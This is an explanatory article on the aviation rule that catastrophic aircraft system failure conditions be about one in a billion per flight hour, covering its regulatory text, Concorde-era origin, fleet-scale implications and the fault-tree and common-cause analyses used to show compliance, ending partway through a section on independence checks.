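# Aviation's One-in-a-Billion Limit on Catastrophic Failures and How It Is Demonstrated

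## What does the rule require of an aircraft's systems?

Before airlines can fly a new design of large passenger aircraft, its manufacturer must show regulators that the aircraft's systems, from hydraulic pumps to cockpit displays, are very unlikely to cause a fatal accident. The accepted limit for the worst outcomes, which would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, is about one in a billion flight hours. One aircraft flying continuously would take more than 100,000 years to log that many hours.

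A regulator approves a design by issuing a type certificate, which covers all the aircraft built to that design. Under eCFR's *Part 25—Airworthiness Standards*, the current online text of the American rules for large aircraft, the company seeking the certificate, called the applicant, "must show compliance with the applicable requirements". The American regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Its European counterpart, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), has a parallel code called CS-25. A manufacturer that wants both agencies to accept its design must satisfy both codes, or obtain an exemption or an equivalent finding where they differ. In August 2024, the FAA's notice *System Safety Assessments* (2024) revised the American rules on system safety, bringing their text much closer to the European one, partly to spare manufacturers that double work.

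The general rule for systems is section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It applies to all equipment on the aircraft, required or optional, apart from a few named exemptions. Structure and flying qualities have their own rules, but section 25.1309 also covers any system the aircraft needs to meet those rules. For example, it covers the device that warns the pilots of a stall but not how the aircraft behaves in the stall.

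### Failures and failure conditions

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the guidance that accompanies the rule, distinguishes failures from errors. A failure is an occurrence that keeps a part from working as intended, whether the part stops working or does the wrong thing. Mistakes by designers, pilots or mechanics are errors, which can cause failures but do not count as failures themselves.

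A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft or on people, caused by one or more failures or errors. For example, losing all pitch control, so that the pilots can no longer raise or lower the nose, is a failure condition, and a burst hydraulic pipe may be one of many failures that can cause it. When judging the effect, the applicant has to consider the phase of flight, bad weather and outside events such as lightning or bird strikes, but not sabotage.

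The billion-hour limit applies to failure conditions, not individual parts, so an applicant does not have to show that a pump or a circuit board fails less than once in a billion hours. Parts fail far more often than that, and the design has to keep their failures from combining to cause a catastrophe. Failure conditions that look harmless individually can also be catastrophic together, so the FAA wants the applicant to examine the functions of the whole aircraft as well as each system on its own.

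### The text of the rule

Paragraph (b) of section 25.1309 covers the aircraft's systems and their components, "evaluated separately and in relation to other systems". As it stood in June 2026, its five items came to this:

1. A catastrophic failure condition "must be extremely improbable" and, as a separate requirement, "must not result from a single failure".
2. A hazardous failure condition has to be extremely remote.
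3. For a major failure condition, remote is enough.
4. The applicant must eliminate every significant latent failure as far as practical. (A latent failure is one that nobody detects and no warning announces when it occurs; it is significant if it could combine with something else to produce a hazardous or catastrophic failure condition.) Where elimination is impractical, the applicant must minimise the time for which the failure can stay hidden. The duty falls away if the system would satisfy items 1 and 2 even with the latent failure already present.
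5. Some catastrophic failure conditions need only two failures, either of which could stay hidden for more than one flight. For these the applicant must show that further fault tolerance is impractical, that the remaining risk is remote once any one latent failure has occurred, and that the latent failures paired with each active failure have a combined probability of no more than 1 in 1,000.

### Severity classes and the probability allowed for each

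The more severe a failure's effect, the rarer the failure has to be. The table lists the FAA's five severity classes and the probability allowed for each, in words and in figures.

| Class | Effect | Allowed probability | Average probability per flight hour | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No requirement | No requirement | The in-flight entertainment stops working |
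| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slight extra work for the crew | Probable | On the order of 10⁻³ or less | The public address system stops working |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | Remote | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less | The crew loses the warning of a dangerous system failure |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a crew too burdened to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less | A thrust reverser moves unexpectedly and seriously injures a mechanic |
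| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less | The pilots lose all pitch control |

Most of the examples are the FAA's own. The FAA lists unwanted movement of the thrust reverser, a device that turns engine thrust forward to slow the aircraft after landing, among the threats to ground crew but doesn't assign it a class. Its entry above follows from the definition of hazardous. The catastrophic example occurred in January 2000, when a worn jackscrew assembly in the tail of Alaska Airlines Flight 261 failed in flight. The crew lost pitch control, and all 88 people on board died.

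The class depends only on the failure's effect, not on whether the equipment is required. The loss of a compulsory transponder may be only minor, while an optional autopilot can have catastrophic failure conditions. Paragraph (b) sets limits only for the three most severe classes. The FAA does not ask for a calculation for minor conditions because it considers ordinary industry practice good enough.

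The boundary between hazardous and catastrophic is less sharp than it looks in the table. A catastrophic condition involves "multiple" deaths, meaning two or more, while a hazardous one may involve fatal injuries to a "relatively small number" of people, a phrase the FAA has not defined. Canada's regulator wanted any death to count as catastrophic, but the FAA declined, citing long-standing practice and the European definition. It also dropped a draft note that defined a small number as one, after manufacturers objected that this was too restrictive. Applicants have drawn the line differently depending on aircraft size, the number of people on board and fleet size, and the FAA still accepts this.

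The probability terms also have legal definitions, based on how often a condition is expected to occur in service. A probable condition is expected at least once in the life of each aircraft. A remote one is not expected to happen to every aircraft but may happen several times across a number of them. An extremely remote one may happen a few times in the combined life of all aircraft of the type, and an extremely improbable one is "not anticipated to occur" in that time.

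A hypothetical fleet shows how the words correspond to the figures. Suppose a manufacturer builds 1,000 aircraft of a type and each flies 60,000 hours, for a total of 60 million hours. A failure condition at 10⁻³ per hour would occur about 60 times on each aircraft. At 10⁻⁵ it would occur about 600 times across the fleet, or less than once per aircraft, and at 10⁻⁷ about six times across the fleet. At 10⁻⁹ the expected number is 0.06, so the chance that it ever occurs in the fleet is roughly one in seventeen.

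The figures are averages. Analysts normally calculate them by dividing the probability of the failure condition on a flight of typical length by the flight's length in hours. A probability of 5 × 10⁻⁹ on a five-hour flight therefore equals 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

### Words in the rule, figures in the guidance

The one-in-a-billion figure appears in chapters 3 and 4 of Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis*, which the FAA issued on 30 August 2024. It does not appear in section 25.1309 or in the legal definitions. The only probability in paragraph (b) of that section is the 1 in 1,000 figure for latent failures.

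An advisory circular describes a means of compliance, which is a method the agency will accept as showing that a rule is met. The FAA notes that the contents "do not have the force and effect of law", and an applicant may propose another method. EASA also publishes acceptable means of compliance alongside its rules. For example, under the guidance for cockpit equipment in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, the applicant lists the applicable requirements, proposes a means of compliance for each, and agrees with the agency in advance which evaluations will count as evidence. EASA expects more rigour for more novel or complex designs.

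The limit is approximate. The probability of a catastrophic failure must be "on the order of" 10⁻⁹ or less, and the FAA interprets that phrase as allowing a factor of three for hazardous and catastrophic conditions. A calculated result of 3 × 10⁻⁹ may therefore pass, and the agency may accept a larger factor case by case. For major conditions, the factor is two. The FAA allows these margins because data on how often components fail are seldom precise enough to support a finer distinction.

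The FAA treats a calculated probability within the guideline as some evidence of compliance, but not necessarily enough. Engineering judgment must also agree with the calculation, and the FAA will not accept the result if experience indicates that the failure condition can occur.

A large fleet can also make it hard to call a failure condition "not anticipated" even when it meets the numerical limit. If the hypothetical fleet flew 600 million hours instead of 60 million, a failure condition with a probability of exactly 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would be expected to occur 0.6 times, and the chance of at least one occurrence would be about 45 percent. The legal test is the wording rather than the number, and the FAA asks for a conservative showing that covers the entire operational life of all aircraft under the certificate.

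### Three demands on catastrophic failure conditions

The applicant has to show that each catastrophic failure condition has a low probability, that no single failure can produce it, and that latent failures stay within limits.

The ban on single failures applies however unlikely the failure is. If the failure of one valve would bring the aircraft down, the design is unacceptable even if the manufacturer calculates that the valve fails once in ten billion hours, a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is a tenth of the limit. A design with two independent valves, either of which can do the job alone, can pass even if each fails once in 100,000 hours. On a one-hour flight, the probability of losing both is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, which is also 10⁻¹⁰.

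The two results are numerically equal but rest on very different evidence. Operators can observe a failure rate of once in 100,000 hours in service. A rate of once in ten billion hours for one part comes almost entirely from a model, and if the model is wrong there is no second valve as a backup. The FAA therefore requires the applicant to assume that any single element, component or connection will fail during any one flight, whatever its calculated probability, and to show that the aircraft survives.

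During consultation on the 2024 revision, Bombardier, Airbus and the Canadian regulator argued that a companion rule, on system failures that affect the aircraft's structure, should exclude single failures that an applicant had shown to be extremely improbable. Boeing disagreed, and the FAA sided with Boeing. The FAA's long-standing position is that a single failure cannot be accepted as extremely improbable, and it had determined that excluding such failures would reduce safety. The revision also restored the ban on catastrophic single failures to the general systems rule. The ban had been accidentally omitted in 1970, but the industry had continued to follow it.

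The FAA allows narrow exceptions. An applicant may disregard a failure if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that it simply would not happen, but the FAA forbids the use of probability to make that case. The agency may also accept a single failure that is catastrophic only in operating or weather conditions that are extremely remote.

The FAA's definition of a single failure includes any group of failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent. If one fire could disable two hydraulic systems, losing both to that fire counts as a single failure. So does losing two computers because the sensor that supplies both has failed. A fluid leak, a lost power supply or the same maintenance mistake made twice can also disable more than one system. Bombardier found the definition in the FAA's 2022 proposal ambiguous and asked for one limited to a single occurrence in one component,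 part or element. The FAA changed the definition to its present wording but refused that limit, because it wants applicants to treat the common-mode failure of several parts as a single failure. An applicant therefore gets no credit for a second copy of a part until it has shown that nothing plausible would disable both.

Once catastrophic single failures have been ruled out, the probability limit applies to the remaining causes, mostly combinations of failures. The calculation matters here because it estimates how often two or three independent failures will occur together.

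Latent failures need separate treatment because an average can hide them. An aircraft whose backup has silently failed is a single failure away from disaster, perhaps for months, even while the average risk across the fleet remains very low. The FAA cites Lauda Air Flight 004, which was lost after a thrust reverser deployed in flight, as an example of this kind of double failure. A third lock was later added to the reverser so that three failures instead of two would have to coincide. The last two items of paragraph (b) push applicants towards such designs, and manufacturers include the limits these items set in the detailed calculations they submit.

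### Fail-safe design

These requirements rest on fail-safe design, in which engineers assume that parts will fail and design the aircraft so that no single failure is catastrophic. In the early years of aviation, engineers worked to a "single fault" criterion or to the fail-safe concept. The FAA began adding probability figures in 1982, when systems had become too complex and too numerous for those criteria alone.

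The FAA lists eleven design principles. Some aim to prevent failures, through sound quality with limits on the service life of parts, and through reliability high enough that several independent failures are unlikely on one flight. Redundancy, meaning more than one independent means of performing a function, lets the function continue after a failure, and separation stops one failure from causing another. The crew has warnings to identify failures and procedures for responding to them, and designers make components easy to check. The design can also limit the damage a failure does, or direct its effects so that they are harmless. The last two principles are safety margins and tolerance of human error. Most designs need a combination of two or more principles.

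Part 25 contains examples of redundancy and separation. A large aircraft must have two radio systems for two-way communication, each within reach of both pilots, and the failure of one must leave the other working. The systems may share an antenna only if the applicant shows that the antenna is reliable enough. An ignition ground wire for one engine may not pass through another engine's fire zone unless the wire is fireproof there, since a fire in one engine could otherwise disable two.

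### What the limit does not cover

The limit of 10⁻⁹ applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately. An aircraft has many of them, and the risks add up. Fifty such conditions, each at the limit, would total 5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, or about three accidents over the 60 million hours of the hypothetical fleet. Paragraph (b) sets no separate cap on that total.

The limit also does not cover accidents from all causes. The calculations leave out mistakes by pilots and mechanics because the FAA does not consider it feasible to assign them probabilities. If the warnings are clear and the workload is reasonable, the analyst may assume that the crew responds correctly. Some mechanical dangers, such as an engine rotor bursting, fall under other rules. The FAA's figures are tools for judging one failure condition at a time, and only when statistics can describe its causes. The FAA states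 explicitly that they are not "accident-rate goals or expectations".

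## Where does the figure of one in a billion come from?

British regulators derived the figure from 1960s accident rates while working on Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner. They set a limit on accidents caused by aircraft systems and divided it by an assumed number of catastrophic failure conditions. The FAA adopted the result in 1982 and still uses it.

### Safety targets before Concorde

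Early airworthiness rules contained no failure rates. Regulators wrote separate requirements for each class of system and called for duplicate or standby equipment "in a somewhat arbitrary fashion" (Tye and Lloyd, *Is it Safe?*, 1981). *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments* (Vincent, 2021) quotes an early code that required designers to guard chain sprockets so that the chain could not jam. Rules this detailed left designers little room to use a better mechanism, but they worked while most systems were simple and self-contained. The main exception was the electrical system, because several others depended on it.

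Automatic landing changed this in the early 1960s. The equipment had so many interdependent parts that nobody could tell by inspection whether it was safe. Regulators therefore began to specify a level of safety and left the designer to show, by analysis and test, that the system reached it. *Reliability, safety and civil aviation* (Tait, 1994) cites a November 1961 paper on automatic landing by the Air Registration Board, then Britain's airworthiness authority. The Board wanted the risk of a fatal accident during an automatic landing to be below one in ten million.

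The Board's staff had been studying the airworthiness of supersonic aircraft since 1956, according to *Progress Towards Certification with Concorde* (1971), a condensed lecture on the project. The Board formed a committee on the subject in 1960, and that work led to the joint Anglo-French rules for Concorde, known as the TSS Standards. The first standard, on safety objectives and system analysis, dates from July 1969.

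### The derivation step by step

The FAA describes the calculation in appendix A of its 2024 circular, and EASA gives a similar account in its guidance. The FAA credits the British Civil Aviation Authority, but that body began work only in 1972, and the papers from the 1960s have the Air Registration Board's name on them.

| Step | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of severe accidents | 10⁻⁶ per flight hour | Accident history, rounded |
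| Share due to aircraft systems | One tenth, or 10⁻⁷ per flight hour | Rough estimate from accident history |
| Ceiling for all system causes in a new design | 10⁻⁷ per flight hour | Policy choice: no worse than existing aircraft |
| Number of catastrophic failure conditions | 100 | Assumption |
| Ceiling for each condition | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | Equal division |

Only the first two steps rest on data, and both use round numbers. The third is a judgment about what is acceptable. EASA reasons that it "seems reasonable" not to allow systems in new aircraft to cause serious accidents more often than systems in earlier aircraft had. For the fourth, EASA says that regulators assumed the hundred conditions "arbitrarily".

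Vincent starts from a different figure, a worldwide rate in the 1970s of about four accidents per million hours from all causes, which makes the share due to systems about four per ten million. He says regulators then chose one per ten million because they wanted an improvement. His figure may differ from EASA's partly because EASA counts only serious accidents with "operational and airframe-related causes". The Concorde standard was already in print in 1969, so a rate from the 1970s could have supported the ceiling later but could not have been its original basis. The two accounts agree on 10⁻⁷ and on the steps that follow, but they differ on whether the ceiling maintained the existing level of safety or raised it.

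The result changes in proportion to each input. With Vincent's accident rate and no allowance for improvement, the limit for each condition would be 4 × 10⁻⁹. If regulators had assumed a thousand conditions instead of a hundred, the limit would be 10⁻¹⁰.

### Why Concorde's standard had no figure for each condition

The Concorde standard set numerical limits for the less severe categories of hazard but none for an individual catastrophic failure condition. It kept the fail-safe ban on catastrophic single failures, and a numerical limit on each condition could have suggested that such a failure was acceptable if it was rare enough. The standard limited only the cumulative probability of all catastrophic failure conditions, to 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

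That total was hard to use because nobody could tell whether an aircraft met it until analysts had calculated the risk from every system and added the results. During Concorde's certification, the British regulators found this onerous and somewhat impractical. Giving each condition a fixed share solved the problem, because the engineers working on the hydraulics could check their result against 10⁻⁹ without waiting for those working on the electrics. The drawback was that no one had to add up the total any more. The regulators also stated that the new figure did not apply to single failures.

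### From British rules to the FAA circulars

The British regulators added the Concorde approach to their general code, the British Civil Airworthiness Requirements. Tait cites a method proposed in January 1969 for assessing systems and a November 1971 revision of the code's section on aeroplanes. By December 1976 the Civil Aviation Authority was publishing a joint European code, JAR-25, on behalf of several countries.

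In the United States, the FAA had amended its systems rule in 1970 to require applicants to consider multiple faults as well as single ones. The amended rule used terms such as "extremely improbable" without giving figures. The FAA's *System Design Analysis* (1982), the first version of today's circular, supplied figures on 7 September 1982 to reduce disagreement about what the terms meant. It described an extremely improbable event, with a probability of 10⁻⁹ or less, as so unlikely that it "need not be considered to ever occur", unless engineering judgment required otherwise.

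The FAA called these ranges goals and treated them as overlapping, because probability estimates are inexact. Designers already used pairs of reliable, independent systems, each with its own internal backup, and the FAA expected that the simultaneous failure of both would generally count as extremely improbable.

The FAA's 1982 circular classed functions as non-essential, essential or critical. "Essential" covered both the British "major" and "hazardous" categories, so applicants had to agree a suitable probability with the FAA within a wide range. In the 1980s the FAA aligned its requirements with those of the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), the European body that preceded EASA. The FAA issued its second circular on 21 June 1988. The JAA's counterpart contains the whole derivation, including the JAA's admission that the assumed number of potential catastrophic failure conditions, one hundred,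 was arbitrary. The JAA kept a separate hazardous category, while the FAA only implied one and did not formally add it until 2024.

The FAA says it kept Concorde's figures in the 2024 circular because aircraft designed with fail-safe techniques, using both the figures and engineering judgment, have been acceptably safe in service. It does not claim that anyone has since confirmed the original inputs.

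### What the limit allows across a fleet

E. Lloyd and W. Tye checked the result against a fleet in *Systematic Safety*, a handbook that the Civil Aviation Authority published in 1982. They assumed 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year, with a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, all at the limit. The fleet flies 300,000 hours a year at a total risk of 10⁻⁷ per hour, so one catastrophic event should occur about every 33 years. Lloyd and Tye considered this close to "virtually never". Ladkin (2024) quotes the passage in *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, a message to a mailing list on system safety.

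Fleets have since grown far beyond 100 aircraft. Ladkin gives 1,115 Boeing 787s in service and between 11,000 and 12,000 Boeing 737s delivered, though not all of the 737s still fly. Take a type with 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 25 years:

5,000 × 3,000 × 25 = 3.75 × 10⁸ flight hours

A single failure condition exactly at 10⁻⁹ would then have an expected 0.375 occurrences. If occurrences are independent and the rate is constant, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.375), or about 31 percent. A hundred such conditions would produce about 37 catastrophic events, or one every eight months. In Lloyd and Tye's fleet, the same hundred conditions would produce an expected 0.75 events over the same 25 years. Regulators would have to lower the limit for each condition to 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to bring the larger fleet's expected total down to that number.

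The legal wording "not anticipated to occur" just about fits a single condition at the limit, since the odds are roughly two to one that it never happens. The wording fits badly once an applicant uses the factor of three that the FAA allows, because at 3 × 10⁻⁹ the expected number of occurrences rises to 1.1 and the chance of at least one rises to 68 percent. For the hundred conditions together, at least one catastrophe is almost certain.

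The 37 events are the highest average the limit allows for a hundred conditions, not a forecast. A design with most of its conditions well below 10⁻⁹ would have far fewer events.

The FAA intended "extremely improbable" to describe a condition that it does not expect to occur on any large passenger aircraft covered by the standard. But each applicant has to assess only its own type, so nobody has to consider the same kind of failure across all the types in service.

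### How many catastrophic failure conditions are there?

The figure of 100 is the weakest number in the derivation. The FAA describes it as a maximum, EASA as an approximate figure, and Lloyd and Tye as a generous assumption ("as many as 100"), but none of them cites a count from a real aircraft. Outsiders would find it difficult to make one because manufacturers can treat their safety assessments as proprietary.

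The count also depends on how an analyst describes the failures. Vincent notes that few conditions are catastrophic at the level of the whole aircraft, giving as examples unrecoverable loss of control and the loss or corruption of all cockpit displays when the pilots are flying on instruments. An analyst who lists the same outcomes by system and by phase of flight will get many more entries. Splitting a condition in this way raises the total risk allowed. A single condition may have a probability of up to 10⁻⁹, but if the analyst splits it into five that each reach the limit, the total is 5 × 10⁻⁹.

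The old assumption is harder to defend for modern aircraft, because when systems share computers, data networks and power supplies, one fault can disturb functions that used to be separate. The FAA accepts a series of system-by-system assessments where the connections are few and simple. For more complex designs, it warns that the applicant may also have to assess combinations of lesser failure conditions. There is no reason to expect the number of these combinations to match an estimate from the Concorde era.

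More than a hundred conditions would not necessarily exceed the original ceiling of 10⁻⁷. Three hundred conditions averaging 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, for example, add up to 9 × 10⁻⁸. The total depends on how many conditions lie close to the limit, and a list of conditions would not show that without their calculated probabilities.

### Different limits for other aircraft

The FAA used the same method for small aeroplanes and reached a limit a thousand times higher. Its *AC 23.1309-1E* (2011), which the agency still lists as active, starts from the rate of fatal accidents in restricted visibility for single-engine aeroplanes under 6,000 pounds (about 2,700 kilograms), which was about 10⁻⁴ per flight hour. The FAA again attributed a tenth of these accidents to systems, which gave 10⁻⁵, but assumed only ten catastrophic failure conditions, so each received 10⁻⁶. The limit is higher because the accident rate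 was a hundred times that of large aircraft and the assumed number of failure conditions was a tenth as large.

| Class | Typical aeroplane | Limit for each catastrophic failure condition, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| I | One piston engine, up to 6,000 pounds | 10⁻⁶ |
| II | Several piston engines, or turbine power, up to 6,000 pounds | 10⁻⁷ |
| III | Piston or turbine power, over 6,000 pounds | 10⁻⁸ |
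| IV | Commuter aeroplane | 10⁻⁹ |

The ban on catastrophic single failures applies in all four classes. The numerical limit varies because it is based on the risk that people already accepted in each kind of flying. A fast, complex aeroplane with considerably more than ten catastrophic conditions may need a lower limit than the usual one for its class, so here the FAA does allow the number of conditions to affect the limit. The FAA's *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016) replaced the weight and engine divisions in the underlying rules with divisions based on performance and risk.

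Regulators had to choose a limit for electric air taxis, which take off vertically, with no accident record to start from. EASA published a common standard in July 2019 because it found that its rules for small aeroplanes and small helicopters differed significantly in their safety objectives, and it thought it unfair for an applicant's starting point to decide which applied. Aviation Today (2019) reported that the new standard's objectives varied by aircraft configuration. In *Special Condition VTOL*, EASA's Tauszig explains that the agency based them on public expectations and set the highest level for commercial passengers and people under the flight path.

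EASA's Category Enhanced includes aircraft that carry passengers over congested areas, and Vincent gives a limit of 10⁻⁹ for this category. Its definition of catastrophe is also stricter, because EASA may class a failure as catastrophic even if the aircraft can still make a controlled emergency landing. A Category Basic aircraft must be able to make such a landing after any failure short of catastrophic.

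The FAA uses different criteria. Its guidance for these aircraft, *Type Certification* (2025), covers battery-electric designs of up to 12,500 pounds with six or fewer passengers, according to the aviation news outlet AIN (2025). The agency's safety objectives depend on which of four certification levels an aircraft falls into. The Air Current, a trade publication, reported that only seating and weight determine the level, and that the FAA had dropped a proposal for stricter requirements when passengers pay. The same air taxi could therefore face a tougher standard in Europe because of who is on board and whom it flies over.

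Vertical, a helicopter magazine, called one catastrophic event per billion hours the "societally acceptable rate" for Category Enhanced. It defended the strict limit by citing forecasts of an air-taxi fleet ten times the size of today's commercial fleet. But at a fixed rate per hour, ten times the flying means ten times the accidents. If regulators had applied that argument to large aircraft, they would have lowered the limit as fleets grew, but they have left it at 10⁻⁹.

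## How does a manufacturer show that a design meets the figure?

The applicant calculates the probability of each catastrophic failure condition from the failure rates of individual parts, which are high enough to observe in service. It must also show that those parts fail independently, because the calculation depends on it. The industry's guideline for this work is *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023), from the engineering standards body SAE International. The FAA recognises the guideline's methods as valid when applicants apply them correctly.

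| Step | Starts from | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Functional hazard assessment | The functions of the aircraft and its systems | Failure conditions, each with a severity class |
| Preliminary system safety assessment | The failure conditions and a proposed layout | Reliability and independence requirements for the parts |
| Failure modes and effects analysis | The parts and the ways each can fail | The effect and rate of each failure, and a list of latent failures |
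| Fault tree analysis | One failure condition and the failure rates | The combinations that cause it, and its probability |
| System safety assessment | The final design, the analyses and test results | Evidence of compliance, required maintenance and crew procedures |

Engineers use fault trees and the other analyses on the proposed design and return to them when the design is final.

### Functional hazard assessment

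This assessment begins early in the project. Engineers take a function, such as pitch control, and ask what would happen if the aircraft lost it completely, lost part of it or performed it wrongly. At this stage it doesn't matter whether cables or computers move the elevators, the hinged tail surfaces that control pitch. Each of these failures is a failure condition, and engineers give it a severity class based on its effects. The class determines how probable the failure condition is allowed to be.

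Loss of a function and malfunction can fall into different severity classes. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, by the Airbus engineers Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, gives the example of the electrical systems that moved the flaps, slats and spoilers on some airliners of the early 1980s. It was generally catastrophic if those surfaces moved without a command, but losing the use of them only gave the crew more work. For the elevators, which control pitch, both kinds of failure could cause a crash, whether they stopped responding or moved hard over on their own.

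The engineers also consider what could lessen or worsen a failure's effects, such as bad weather, smoke in the cockpit, a long diversion or the crew's ability to recognise the problem. Where the effects are complex, the FAA may expect tests or simulation to confirm the severity class. Losing a failure warning counts as a major failure condition in its own right unless the applicant shows otherwise.

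The weak point of this analysis is that it depends on engineers identifying every failure condition. If they overlook one, nobody gives it a probability limit or draws a fault tree for it. No calculation can reveal the omission, so the FAA relies on experienced judgment and on early discussion with the applicant.

The FAA has a separate rule for jammed controls. The applicant must assume that a control surface or a pilot's control has jammed at any position it normally takes, and show that the aircraft can still land. Any further failures that would prevent a safe landing must have a combined probability of no more than 1 in 1,000. The applicant may leave out jams just before touchdown if it has reduced their risk as far as practical.

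The severity class also determines how much analysis the applicant must do. For minor conditions, the FAA accepts a review of the design and installation. For major ones, a good service history on similar equipment is often enough. Hazardous and catastrophic conditions normally require a detailed analysis that is partly quantitative, although engineering judgment may be enough for a very simple, conventional installation. An applicant that relies on similarity to an older complex system must show that the older design complies, which usually requires access to all of that system's design data.

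### Preliminary system safety assessment

The preliminary assessment tests a proposed layout against the limits. One layout that passed is the pitch control of the Airbus A340-600, which entered service in 2002. According to Traverse and colleagues, the system has four computers, any one of which can control the aircraft. A primary computer normally moves both elevators with pressure from the "green" hydraulic system. If that computer or one of its actuators fails, a second primary computer takes over, using the "blue" system for the left elevator and the "yellow" system for the right. Two simpler secondary computers back these up. Three computers would have met the safety objectives, but Airbus added a fourth so that an airline could dispatch an aircraft with one computer out of order.

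Engineers also have to divide the limit among the possible causes before suppliers can design to it. Suppose a simpler aircraft has two pitch-control channels and needs only one of them. The engineers might allow 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour for the loss of both channels and keep the rest of the 10⁻⁹ for other causes, such as loss of hydraulic power. On a four-hour flight, each channel can then have a failure rate of one in 100,000 hours, provided the two fail independently. The engineers therefore give the supplier a failure rate to meet and a list of things the channels may not share.

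### Failure modes and effects analysis

This analysis works upwards from the parts. Engineers record the ways each part can fail, how often each failure happens, what it does to the system and the aircraft, and whether anyone would notice. For example, a position sensor on an elevator might send no signal or a wrong one. A missing signal is easy to detect, but the computer could use a wrong one unless something else checks it.

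Modern electronics contain too many components for an exhaustive analysis of this kind, so engineers often group them by function and consider failures such as "loss of command signal". The FAA warns that this adds uncertainty and suggests ways to compensate, such as assuming that every failure of a unit produces the failure condition under study.

Analysts can also miss obscure failures because they typically examine only the main ways a part fails. The FAA gives the example of an intermittent short circuit in the path of a monitored signal, which could stop the monitor from catching a fault. Such a failure can leave an apparently fail-safe design vulnerable to a single failure. Fault trees help engineers find where this would matter.

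### Fault trees and Markov models

A fault tree starts at the top with one failure condition, such as the loss of all pitch control, and works down to its causes through two main kinds of junction. The event above an AND gate happens only if every failure below it occurs, while any one failure is enough at an OR gate. In the two-channel aircraft, the top junction is an AND gate because pitch control is lost only if both channels fail. Below it, each channel has an OR gate because the channel stops if its computer, actuator or power supply fails.

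With three parts in each channel, the tree has nine minimal cut sets, each pairing a part from one channel with a part from the other. If both channels shared one power supply, that supply would be a minimal cut set on its own. The design would violate the ban on catastrophic single failures, and the engineers would know this before calculating any probabilities.

Fault trees are less convenient when the order of failures matters. Suppose a monitor disconnects the elevator computer if the computer fails. If the monitor fails first, a later computer fault can move the elevator. If the computer fails first, the monitor disconnects it, and a later monitor failure does no harm.

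A Markov model handles this by listing the states the system can be in, such as "all working", "monitor failed" and "computer disconnected", with a rate for each move between them. It can include repairs as moves back to a working state. If the monitor and the computer both work at the start of a flight of t hours and fail at rates λₘ and λ꜀, the probability that the monitor fails first and the computer then fails, which is the dangerous order, is about ½λₘλ꜀t². An AND gate that ignored the order would give twice that probability.

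Markov models grow quickly with the number of parts. Ten parts that can each be working or failed give 1,024 possible states, and twenty give more than a million. The FAA recommends Markov analysis where fault trees are hard to use, mainly for systems with complex changes of state.

### The arithmetic

For a part with a constant failure rate λ per hour, the probability of failure during an exposure time of t hours is:

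P = 1 − e^(−λt) ≈ λt

The exposure time is the interval between one point at which the part is known to work and the next. The approximation is close when λt is small. At λt = 0.01, for example, the exact probability is 0.00995.

If a minimal cut set contains independent failures A and B, its probability is the product:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

The probability of the whole failure condition is approximately the sum over all its minimal cut sets. The sum is slightly too high because it counts a flight twice if two cut sets occur on it, but for rare failures the difference is negligible. Dividing by the average flight length T gives the figure that the applicant compares with the limit:

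Average probability per flight hour = P(failure condition on a flight) / T

For the two-channel aircraft, with each channel failing once in 100,000 hours and an average flight of four hours, the calculation is:

- One channel fails: 10⁻⁵ × 4 = 4 × 10⁻⁵ per flight
- Both channels fail: (4 × 10⁻⁵)² = 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ per flight
- Per flight hour: 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ / 4 = 4 × 10⁻¹⁰

The loss of both channels is therefore within its share of the limit. The hourly rate rises with flight length because a longer flight gives the second channel more time to fail after the first. On a 12-hour flight, the rate for the same channels would be 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. For twin-engine aircraft that fly far from a diversion airport, the FAA requires the analysis to use the maximum flight duration with the longest diversion.

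If a failure condition matters only during a brief phase of flight, such as landing, the FAA tells applicants to divide its probability per flight by one hour, whatever the flight length. This prevents a long flight from making the risk look smaller. A landing failure with a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁹ on a five-hour flight therefore counts as 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, not the 10⁻⁹ that dividing by five hours would give.

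### The effect of a common cause

Suppose that one channel failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both channels, such as overheating in a shared equipment bay. Both channels then fail from a common cause at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. This rate is not multiplied by the probability of a second failure, because a single event disables both channels.

| Way of losing both channels | Average probability per flight hour |
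|---|---|
| Two independent failures | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| One common cause | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Total | About 1 × 10⁻⁷ |

The common cause contributes 250 times as much as the independent failures and raises the total to a hundred times the limit. A third identical channel would reduce the contribution from independent failures to 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴, but the total would stay at about 10⁻⁷ if the same event disabled all three.

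To bring the total down to 10⁻⁹, the engineers would have to reduce the common-cause rate to 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one in every 17,000 channel failures. Failure records could hardly confirm a proportion that small. Each channel fails once in 100,000 hours, so 17,000 failures would take about 1.7 billion channel hours.

A low failure rate would not be enough to show compliance, because the ban on catastrophic single failures also covers common causes. The applicant has to examine the design for shared weaknesses.

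### Three checks on independence

A zonal safety analysis examines the aircraft one area at a time. Engineers look at which systems sit close together and ask whether a tolerable failure in one could damage its neighbours. Two hydraulic systems that are separate on a diagram, for example, may have pipes that run side by side through the tail. Engineers also consider maintenance errors and how installers route and support wiring.
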